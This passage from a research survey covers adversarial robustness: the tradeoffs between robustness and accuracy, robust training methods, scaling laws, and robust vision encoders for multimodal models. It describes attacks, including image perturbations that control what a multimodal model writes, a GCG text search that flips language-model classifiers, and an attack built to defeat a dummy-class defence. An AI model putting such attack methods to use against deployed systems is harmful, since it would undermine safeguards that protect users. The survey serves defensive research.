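The two-sphere task of Gilmer and colleagues shows that training can fail to find a robust and accurate classifier even when one exists. The task is to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. A boundary halfway between the two classifies every point correctly, and no change smaller than 0.15 can alter the answer. Yet even a network trained on 50 million points misclassified some points close to typical ones on the inner sphere.

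Human vision is often cited as proof that a system can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision also gives up some accuracy for robustness.

When classes overlap, even the best classifier makes some ordinary errors. For a task with two such classes, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the classifier that makes the fewest ordinary errors, by giving each input its more probable label, with the one that makes the fewest errors under attacks of size up to ε. They prove that the boundary between the classes moves between the two classifiers by at most a constant times ε if it is smooth, and by at most a constant times √ε if it has corners.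 Robust training in effect adds a penalty for data close to the boundary, which favours a shorter boundary that cuts across corners.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR image with 3,072 values and a budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$, that expression is about 0.999, so the bound hardly limits the movement. The square root of the same budget is about 0.18.

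The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues holds for any classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers and attribute earlier impossibility results to classifiers that were too simple. The two theorems are compatible because Morris and colleagues limit how far the boundary moves, not how many inputs change sides when it does. In the task with 10,000 weak features, shifting each value by only 0.06 moves nearly all the data across the averaging classifier's boundary. That task also falls outside the assumptions of Morris and colleagues' theorem, because its strong feature takes only two values instead of varying smoothly.

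The guarantee is also far from practical for pictures. For smooth boundaries, the constant in front of $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, $d$. With a finite sample, the theorem requires at least about $\epsilon^{-Cd}$ training examples, where $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR pictures with $\epsilon = 8/255$, even $C = 1.5$ gives a required sample size with more than 6,900 digits.

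### How too little data creates a conflict

Some tasks have a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but finding it takes more data than finding one that is only accurate. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed this with a model in which all features are equally informative. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) restate the model in *Robust Alignment*. Each class has an average input, θ for the label +1 and −θ for the label −1, and every input is its class average plus random noise that is equally strong in every value. A simple way to learn the task is to multiply each training input by its label, average the results to estimate θ, and use the estimate as the weights of a linear classifier.

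Suppose each input has 10,000 values, θ is +1 or −1 in each position, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.5. With one training input, this method classifies more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly, but almost none under attack. Robust accuracy rises to about 29% with four training inputs and exceeds 99% with ten. Clean accuracy is nearly perfect throughout, so robustness doesn't require giving it up in this example.

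Weights learned from the single training input are very noisy. The resulting errors mostly cancel out on new inputs, but an attacker can make them add up, as in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues. Averaging more training inputs removes this noise. In the general result, the extra data needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

The same model shows why unlabelled data can help. The classifier learned from one labelled input resists attacks poorly, but it labels clean inputs almost without error. It can therefore label ten new inputs, and averaging those newly labelled inputs gives a robust classifier. Wang, Ye and colleagues proved a version of this in which a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to the square root of the dimension closes the gap.

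Robust self-training applies the idea to pictures:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled pictures.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

The standard model labels only clean pictures, so it never has to withstand an attack. Its mistakes carry over into the new model, so the method depends on an accurate standard model and on unlabelled pictures that belong to the classes in question. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) also traced much of the conflict to limited data and proposed this kind of training as a remedy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, credit most of the impressive recent progress to methods that add real or generated pictures. They say methods without extra data still typically lose more than ten points of clean accuracy.

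An experiment by Tsipras and colleagues suggests that a shortage of data is not the whole explanation. They trained standard and robust networks on training sets of different sizes. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, much as other ways of varying the training images do. As the training sets grew, the advantage shrank, and eventually the robust networks fell behind the standard ones. If a shortage of data were the only problem, the robust networks would probably have caught up instead. They might still do so with far larger datasets, since the experiment stopped at the size of ordinary benchmarks.

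### A conflict that unlimited data leaves in place

Whether more data removes the conflict depends on how reliability is distributed among the features. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) shows this in a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The model receives labelled examples of a new task in its input, then classifies one more item without changing its weights. The attacker can alter only that last item, and the ℓ2 norm of the change is limited.

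In each task, feature $i$ has a mean $\mu_i$ on the label's side of zero and a variance $\lambda_i$. In the simplest case, where the features vary independently, the best classifiers without and with an attacker give it these weights:

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

The number τ is zero when there is no attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. A large weight on a feature with a small mean is useful if the feature hardly varies, but an attacker can easily reverse that mean, and the large weight then hurts accuracy.

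An example with two features shows the conflict. Suppose the first has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Without an attacker, the best classifier gives the second feature 30 times as much weight as the first and is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each input by up to 0.5 in ℓ2 distance reduces its accuracy to 5.7%. The best classifier under that attack gives the second feature somewhat less weight than the first. It is right 72.5% of the time under attack, but only 88.8% of the time on clean inputs. Both classifiers already have the best possible weights for their conditions, so more data would not improve either.

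If every feature varied equally, as in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the two formulas would give weights in the same proportions, and robustness and accuracy would not conflict in the end. Robustness would still take more data, and Kumano found the same for examples supplied in the input. To come equally close to the best possible error, ordinary classification needs one example, while robust classification needs a number that grows with the square root of the dimension.

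Kumano proved that adversarial training on enough tasks brings a sufficiently deep linear transformer arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error under attack, including on tasks outside its training. Ordinary training does not, even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless the features are equally variable. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs, even with unlimited data.

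Kumano then tried ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks whose classes were absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, it lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% and raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%. The theory covers only data with a bell-shaped distribution, so these results are consistent with it but don't show that the same mechanism is responsible. The scores also varied by several points from run to run.

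### When the budget demands the wrong answer

A sensible answer can lower a model's robustness score. If an attack alters a picture of a horse until it looks like a deer, for example, the answer "deer" is marked wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argued that training a model to ignore all changes up to a certain size makes it ignore changes that matter if that limit is too large. An attacker could then change what a picture shows without changing the model's answer.

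With the two spheres, for example, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move points from either sphere to a distance of 1.15 from the centre. Whatever label a classifier gives those points is wrong for one of the two classes. More data or computing power would not help, since the definition requires two different labels for the same point.

This problem is closely related to the proof of Tsipras and colleagues. In their task, a disguised input might have a strong feature of +1 and weak features averaging −0.03. Among natural inputs with those values, only about 3 in 10 million have the label +1. Someone who knew everything about the natural data would therefore answer −1, and the robustness score would count that as an error. The proof holds whether or not the score is fair, but its fairness depends on whether the weak features are part of what the label means. Most people would say that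 the faint patterns in a photograph of a frog aren't part of what "frog" means, and that the altered picture still shows a frog.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures to be invalid, which is the best evidence of how often the budget is too large for real pictures. Nobody has measured how much clean accuracy models lose from training on similarly invalid pictures, though a developer could test this by giving each training picture a budget that leaves its content intact.

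### Hard pictures in the training set

Several recent studies look for the source of the conflict in particular training pictures rather than in the task as a whole. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a network got them wrong during training. They then adversarially trained some networks without the 10,000 hardest pictures and others without the 10,000 easiest.

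| Adversarial training on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 pictures | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| All but the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| All but the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Leaving out the hardest pictures made the network more robust but less accurate, so including them creates a small version of the same conflict. The reason seems to be that the network memorises them. When Lee and colleagues included the 5,000 hardest pictures in adversarial training, the network learned to withstand attacks on up to 100% of them. When they left those pictures out, it withstood attacks on none of them, so what it had learned about each one did not come from the rest of the data.

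A network trained adversarially on only the 10,000 hardest pictures had 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% under attack, the latter worse than guessing. Ordinary training on the same pictures gave 77.60% clean accuracy, almost as high as with the 10,000 easiest. The hard pictures therefore contain much information that helps ordinary classification, but little that survives an attack.

Lee and colleagues also proved that adding hard pictures lowers robust accuracy, but they assumed that such pictures contain no robust features. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof, though they don't establish what makes the pictures hard either. Some may be mislabelled, and others may be so close to another class that a change within the budget could alter what they show.

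*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) disputes the common view that networks fail to learn hard pictures well enough. Wang and Liu measured how much attacks changed a network's scores. In a standard network, successful attacks changed the scores more than failed ones did, as one would expect, but in an adversarially trained network they changed them less. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training makes the network too insensitive to changes in hard pictures, and that attacks still succeed because these pictures lie too close to the decision boundary. They propose that the scores should change steadily as the attack grows, as long as the label stays the same.

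The experiments in *Robust Alignment* point in a similar direction. The researchers identified the training pictures that an attack with less than a tenth of the usual budget could make the network misclassify. Weakening or removing the attack on those pictures during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable weaker attack raised its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other pictures made the network much less robust. Adversarial training therefore seems to lose some accuracy on pictures near the decision boundary without gaining robustness.

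### Methods that reduce the gap

*Robust Alignment* applies this by using weaker attacks on pictures near the boundary. It also makes two varied copies of each picture, for example by cropping, attacks both, and blends the results. The network's answer for the blend should match its answers for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions, so its scores have to change gradually between the copies.

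*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* adds a dummy class for each real one, so a system trained on CIFAR-10 has 20 outputs instead of 10. Training steers clean pictures of frogs mainly towards "frog" and attacked ones mainly towards the dummy "frog", with the other label as the second choice in each case. If the trained system picks the dummy, the program reports "frog". The aim was to avoid forcing clean and attacked pictures into a single class, because many attacked pictures had defeated all four training methods tested.

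The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Method and test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, AutoAttack | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| TRADES, AutoAttack | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| Robust Alignment, AutoAttack | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| Dummy classes, AutoAttack | 88.81% | 58.61% |
| Dummy classes, attack designed for them | 88.81% | 29.52% |

Dummy classes gained about 6 and 12 points over PGD training under AutoAttack, but the gains did not hold up against an attack designed for them. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, point out that AutoAttack only tries to push a picture out of its true class. The easiest way out leads to that class's dummy twin, which the program converts back into the right answer. Their attack lowers the scores of the true class and its twin together, so the picture has to end up in a wrong class.

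This made the network more accurate on clean inputs but much less robust than plain PGD training does. A developer can make the same trade more easily by lowering the weight on the robustness term in TRADES. At about 88% clean accuracy, a network trained with TRADES still had over 40% accuracy under PGD, though PGD is a weaker attack than the new one.

The gains from Robust Alignment are smaller. It adds 0.77 points of clean accuracy and 1.20 points of robust accuracy over PGD training, and 0.05 and 0.80 points on a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10. Adding it to ReBAT, an earlier robust training method, on a slightly different ResNet raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. In the same comparison, the method of Wang and Liu scored 82.27% and 50.75%. An older method, averaging the network's weights over the course of training, had the highest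 clean accuracy, at 83.50%, but the lowest robust accuracy, at 49.89%.

Waseda and colleagues address a conflict within the training procedure. Many robust methods penalise a network for representing a clean picture and its attacked version differently. The network can reduce this penalty by moving the attacked version's representation towards the clean one, as intended, or by degrading the clean one. Their asymmetric method lets the penalty change only the attacked version's representation. A small extra network between the two representations allows a looser match. Like AdvProp, the method also uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked pictures.

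Waseda and colleagues report that their method had the highest sum of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack in most of their comparisons. When they raised the perturbation budget used in training to 9/255, their network also beat LBGAT, a leading rival, on both measures. This is more convincing than a higher sum, which counts a point of clean accuracy as equal to a point of accuracy under attack.

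### How much of the conflict is unavoidable

The proofs show that some tasks force a choice between robustness and accuracy, however much data and computing power a developer has, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. That depends on how often the features that survive an attack are enough to determine the label, which corresponds to $p$ in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Nobody has measured this for photographs. The robust models trained so far give only a lower limit, because better training or more data might allow models to make better use of the same features.

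The reported losses fit the idea that $p$ varies between tasks. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 0.4 points on MNIST, where the shape of a digit nearly always determines its label, by about 8 points on CIFAR-10, and probably by more on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. A shortage of data could produce the same pattern, since CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. Larger datasets could help distinguish the two explanations, because a loss caused by too little data should keep shrinking as the dataset grows, while a loss built into the task should level off above zero.

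The part of the conflict that comes from the definition is in principle the easiest to remove, by choosing budgets too small to change what a picture shows. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the averaging classifier would keep most of its accuracy under attack if the budget were below η. But an attacker doesn't have to stay within such a budget.

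## What more data, larger models and more computing power do for robust training

If too little data causes much of the conflict between robustness and accuracy, adding data should raise both, and on CIFAR-10 it has. Robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen from 44% for the model of Mądry and colleagues to about 75%, and the clean accuracy of the leading robust models has also risen. But each further point takes far more computing power than the last, and researchers who have extrapolated the trend expect scale alone to fall short.

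### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, few enough for a network to memorise during adversarial training. Researchers first added unlabelled photographs, then pictures from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures like those they were trained on. Gowal and colleagues reported 63.58% robust accuracy in 2021 with a million generated pictures. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with a better diffusion model, and Peng and colleagues reached 71.07% by also changing the design of the network. Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 73.71% with a larger network and 300 million different generated pictures. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate.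 The highest score that Bunzel lists is 75.28%, from a modified network the same size as Bartoldson and colleagues' best.

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with different sizes, losses, numbers of attack steps and training lengths, with and without a million generated pictures. To find out which choices mattered most, they fitted a separate model to predict robust accuracy from these settings. The most useful predictors were the use of generated pictures, the choice of loss and the number of weights. Without generated pictures, results depended heavily on the loss and on whether the network's weights were averaged over training, but adding the pictures made those choices matter less and network size matter more.

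Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of generated images by training the same vision transformer for the same length of time on different mixtures of real and generated images. They measured robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is slightly weaker than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
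| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated pictures raised both scores by about 17 points without additional training steps. The network trained on them alone did almost as well as the one trained on the best mixture. Vision transformers overfit small datasets especially easily, so the benefit is probably smaller for other designs.

Network size and training time had smaller effects. Wu and colleagues started from a model with 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. Using a larger network, which trained about a third as fast, added 0.86 points, and training the original network three times as long added 1.21 points. Their record model combined the larger network with five times as much training. It gained 3.66 points over the starting model and took about 16 times as much computing time.

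The record model also had 95.76% clean accuracy, compared with 87.14% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. WideResNet-28-10, an older network common in this research, scores about 96.0% with ordinary training, so the record model nearly matches it. This supports the view that a shortage of data caused much of the earlier loss in accuracy. It doesn't show that the loss has disappeared, because the standard network had neither the newer design nor the generated pictures, and the best standard models score 99.50%.

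### A formula for the loss under attack

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict how well a model will do from its size and the amount of data it trains on. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings, with scores from 1.65 to 35.54 on a measure of picture quality called FID. A lower FID means the generated pictures are statistically more like real ones, and zero would mean a perfect match.

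Their main formula for the loss under attack is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The loss is that of TRADES, so it combines errors on clean pictures with sensitivity to attack. A larger network shrinks the left-hand term, and more pictures shrink the middle one. The right-hand term is a floor that neither can lower, though better pictures can.

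The researchers fitted most of the constants to 40 training runs with the best generator. They then kept those constants fixed and used three other sets of pictures to fit the two exponents on FID. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets they had left out of the fitting. They excluded runs in which small networks trained on large, high-quality datasets, because those networks had too little capacity to benefit from the data. Including these runs hardly changed the constants.

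The laws also implied that the 2023 model with 70.69% robust accuracy was too large for the amount of data it had seen. With the same computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network on more pictures, using 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy. According to the laws, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the generated pictures are good.

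Their best model had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million pictures, counting repeats. With an FID of 1.65, the formula gives it a loss of about 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.56 = 0.70. The researchers convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own models:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The formula predicts about 74% accuracy under PGD, close to the 73.71% the model scored under AutoAttack. The model was larger than any used to fit the formula and was trained on five times as many images, so this is a fair test of a modest extrapolation.

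The three terms also show why progress is slow. The floor accounts for four-fifths of the remaining loss. Doubling both the network and the dataset takes four times as much computing power but lowers the other two terms by only about 15%, which adds 1.5 points of robust accuracy.

### How far the plateau can be trusted

With a network of unlimited size and unlimited perfect pictures, only the 0.48 remains, which corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy. That is close to the researchers' estimate of how accurately people label the attacked pictures. With the best generator they used, the limit would be about 84%.

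Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human robustness would require roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data, which would take 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024 about 3,000 years. According to their formula, that much computing would be best used to train a network with about 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion pictures.

These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the runs used to fit the laws. By the researchers' own formula for compute, those runs took between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, and their best model took a little over 10²¹. The human-level estimate is nearly a billion times larger than their largest run, and a small error in an exponent would change the estimate enormously.

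The plateau also depends on the kind of curve used. One of the three methods fits a power law to the lowest loss reached at each level of computing. A power law has no floor, so the predicted loss keeps falling as computing increases. For one set of generated pictures, this method predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, or about 88% robust accuracy. The two methods that include a floor predict 0.61 and 0.63, or about 80% and 79%. All three fit the existing runs, but the power law predicts accuracy eight or nine points higher than the others well before 10³⁰ operations. The slow progress over the next few doublings is much better established than the ceiling of 90%.

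Debenedetti and colleagues are more pessimistic about computing power. Among the most robust of their 320 models at each level of computing, robust accuracy grew in proportion to the amount of computing raised to the power of 0.01. At that rate, a hundred times as much computing would raise a model's robust accuracy from 60% to only about 63%.

The data cover only two orders of magnitude, so extrapolating to human level would be pointless. With an exponent of 0.01, going from 60% to 90% would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as much computing. But any exponent between 0.005 and 0.015 rounds to 0.01, and across that range the required increase varies from less than a trillion times to more than 10³⁵ times.

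The growth was probably slower because Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated pictures, so additional computing went into larger networks, more attack steps and more passes over the same data. They noticed that models trained with generated pictures improved faster with scale. They also couldn't reproduce the 63.58% that Gowal and colleagues reported, getting 59.92% from the same recipe despite carefully checking their code and settings. Some published gains may therefore depend on small details of training as well as on scale.

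### Why fitting data smoothly may take a large network

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, offer a theoretical reason for robust networks to be large. A robust function has to be smooth, meaning its output can't change much when its input changes slightly. They measure smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the ℓ2 size of the input change that caused it.

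Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ values each. About $n$ weights are enough to fit the labels. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a model with $p$ weights that fits noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. To keep this small, the model needs about $nd$ weights, or $d$ times as many as it needs for the fit alone. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, that is about 154 million instead of 50,000.

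The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Part of each label is noise that the input cannot predict, and the model fits the labels more closely than this noise should allow, so it has memorised some of it.
- The inputs come from a distribution, or a mixture of a limited number of distributions, on which any smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are an example.
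- The weights are not astronomically large, and small changes to them change the output only slightly.

The proof is a counting argument. A smooth function is nearly constant on such inputs, so the chance that any particular smooth function matches the noise in $n$ labels shrinks exponentially with $nd$. The number of meaningfully different functions that a model can represent grows exponentially with $p$. So $p$ has to be comparable to $nd$ before any smooth function among them is likely to match the noise.

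This is a minimum size for memorising noise smoothly, and a network of that size won't necessarily be robust. The bound doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise. This matters for training on generated pictures, because 500 million of them would give an $nd$ of about 1.5 trillion, thousands of times the number of weights in Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. Photographs also vary in fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the minimum for real pictures may be much smaller.

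Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested whether a lack of capacity limits today's robust networks. They used networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which makes it possible to prove that a prediction can't change within a given ℓ2 distance. After 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10, one network fitted nearly all the training pictures with a guaranteed margin of 1, twice the usual ℓ2 perturbation limit. Its guarantees on new pictures were much worse. The network was therefore large enough to fit its training data but had difficulty generalising from them.

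### How much data robust learning can require

A theorem by Prach and Lampert shows how severe that difficulty can be. In their artificial task, each input has $d$ values. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is a fixed but arbitrary function of those values. The last value is tiny, and its sign always equals the label.

An accurate classifier only has to read the sign of the last value. An attacker can set that value to zero, so a robust classifier needs the correct label for each pattern of the other values. Such a classifier exists and would be right 100% of the time, even under attack. But the function that assigns labels to patterns is arbitrary, so a learner can't use the labels of some patterns to infer the rest.

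With only 23 values per input, there are about 4.2 million patterns, and a learner with 50,000 training examples sees at most 1.2% of them. It has to guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average, whatever method it uses. Each added value doubles the number of examples needed, whereas in the model of Schmidt and colleagues that number grows only with the square root of the number of values. Unlabelled data also helps less here. A standard classifier could label it perfectly, but the learner would still have to see most of the patterns.

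CIFAR-10 shares some of the task's structure, although photographs aren't arbitrary in this way. Prach and Lampert split the pictures into 3,072 independent directions, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each. They removed the 512 directions with the most variation, which left about 2% of the total variation. A standard network trained on what remained still labelled about 85% of test pictures correctly, but an attacker can easily overwrite such faint signals. The 16 directions with the most variation hold about 72% of the total, but a standard network trained on them alone labelled only about 43% correctly. When they combined those 16 with the faint directions and left out the ones in between, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy, while robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy.

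They also trained networks on different-sized parts of CIFAR-10, adjusting the number of passes through the data so that every network received the same amount of computing. Each doubling of the data raised the share of test pictures with a guaranteed correct answer by about five points. Extra computing without extra data helped much less. These guarantees cover an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, far smaller than the changes an attacker can make at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The gains also have to shrink eventually, and on the easier MNIST digits they already do. The rate of five points per doubling is therefore weak evidence of how fast the RobustBench scores will rise.

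### Robust training on pictures from the web

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested two large adversarially trained networks on ImageNet, Swin-B and a version of ConvNeXt-B. Both had about 76% accuracy on clean images and 56.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best ImageNet model on the RobustBench ranking has 62.12% robust accuracy.

Captioned pictures from the web provide far more training data. The standard approach, CLIP, trains one network on pictures and another on captions so that the two produce similar lists of numbers when a picture and a caption belong together. The picture network, called a vision encoder, can then be used in a chatbot to process pictures, with a small connecting layer that converts its output into a form the chatbot's language model can use. This combination is called a multimodal model, and an attacker can control what it writes by changing the picture.

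*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared vision encoders in the same multimodal model, LLaVA, whose language model has 7 billion weights. The model captioned photographs and answered questions about them. The researchers scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote and can exceed 100. The attacks had full access to the model and a budget of 8/255, twice what most of the robust encoders had trained against. The table gives averages over two caption datasets and four question datasets, with 500 pictures from each.

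| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE: CLIP, then adversarial training on ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16: adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G: adversarial training on web data, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
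| AdvXLCLIP-L: adversarial training on web data only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as the ordinary CLIP encoder, scored about four points lower than it on clean captions and less than three points lower on clean questions. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, averaged 100.0 on clean captions, practically the same as ordinary CLIP, and 44.2 under attack. Large-scale robust training can therefore work with very little loss of performance on ordinary pictures. Under attack, however, even AdvXLCLIP-L lost more than half its caption score and half its correct answers.

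FARE does worse under attack partly because its designers kept its output close to that of the original CLIP encoder, so that developers could swap it into existing multimodal models without retraining them. Malik and colleagues argue that this constraint limits how robust FARE can become. They instead trained the connecting layer and the language model to work with each robust encoder.

They conclude that adversarial training on pictures together with text is the decisive factor, and that scale with pictures alone is not enough. Their evidence that large-scale training matters is strong, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of text from that of scale, because the picture-only encoder, ViT-B/16, was smaller than the AdvXL encoders and had seen far less data. A better test would use an encoder trained adversarially on web pictures without captions. The best evidence that text matters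 is that AdvXLCLIP-L beat AdvXL-G, which had been further trained to classify ImageNet pictures. That extra training may have removed some of what the encoder had learned from captions.

### A robust encoder has to come first

Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the whole multimodal model, using three-step PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this training lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on clean questions from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both scores were zero under the strong attack.

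With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training improved robustness slightly. The caption score under attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%, while the clean scores fell to 92.1 and 49.4%. These gains depended on training only the connecting layer and the language model. When the encoder was also updated, the caption score under attack fell to 35.1, probably because this last stage of training uses much less data than the encoder's original training and can damage what the encoder learned there.

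For developers who can't afford robust training, the researchers tested a much cheaper defence: adding random noise to each picture before the model sees it. This raised the scores of the model with ordinary CLIP on attacked pictures from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little effect on clean pictures. The noise seems to disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen changes. It raised the similarity between the ordinary encoder's outputs for the attacked and clean versions of a picture from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 would mean the same direction. For the robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so there was little left to correct.

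Athalye and colleagues broke earlier random defences by averaging the attack over many random versions of the picture. Malik and colleagues tried this kind of attack, and the noise still helped. But they say the noise does not protect against an attacker who has full access to the model and adapts fully to the defence. Noise may therefore be useful against attackers who don't know how the system processes its pictures, but the results don't show that it can replace a robust encoder. Warning the model in its instructions that a picture might have been tampered with helped only slightly.

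Developers can also use more computing power when the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can greatly improve results on attacked inputs, provided training has prepared the model to follow its security instructions on such inputs. Better results on clean inputs did not necessarily carry over to attacked ones.

### The cost of training larger text models

The image studies measure how much robustness a developer gains from additional computing. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines how much computing it takes to bring larger language models to the same level of robustness. Its case study uses Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, trained to recognise spam. The GCG attack uses gradients to search for text that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. The target was an attack success rate below 10% when GCG could run for 128 search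 steps.

The computing needed to reach the target grew with model size raised to a power of about 0.6. The estimate stayed between 0.55 and 0.66 when the researchers left out any one model size. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much computing for adversarial training. Its original training would need ten times as much, because all the Pythia models were originally trained on the same amount of text. As the models grew, adversarial training thus required less computing relative to the original training.

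Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to learn, but each example took more computing power, which outweighed the savings. The type of attack used in training also mattered. No model of any size reached the target after training against a weaker attack that inserts random tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads). Even when a model reaches the target, an attacker who searches for longer than 128 steps may succeed more often.

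## Whether more capable systems become harder to deceive on their own

Large-scale adversarial training is expensive, and developers could do without it if systems became harder to deceive simply by getting better at their ordinary work. This may happen, because no competent observer would call a slightly altered picture of a frog a horse. Being fooled may just be incompetence, which should fade as systems improve. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that if better average performance carried over to the worst case, ordinary progress would make systems robust.

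A more capable system might withstand an attack that fooled earlier systems and still fail against a new one. Testing it with an attack that wasn't adapted to it can therefore show only whether that attack works less well than before. To measure whether the gap between ordinary and worst-case performance is closing, researchers must develop a new attack against the system and compare its performance under that attack with its performance on ordinary inputs.

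### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

Most AI systems make many ordinary mistakes, so it is hard to rule out incompetence as the reason they are easy to fool. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that earlier attacks on simulated robots had this problem. The robots performed worse than people, so more capable ones might have resisted the attacks.

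The board game Go is a cleaner test. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and the program KataGo plays far better than any person. An attacker can make only legal moves, and the rules determine who won, so nobody can object that the attack changed the right answer. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, so its opponent in training was always trying to win. Idealised versions of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

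KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It can also search ahead before each move, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. Even without search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

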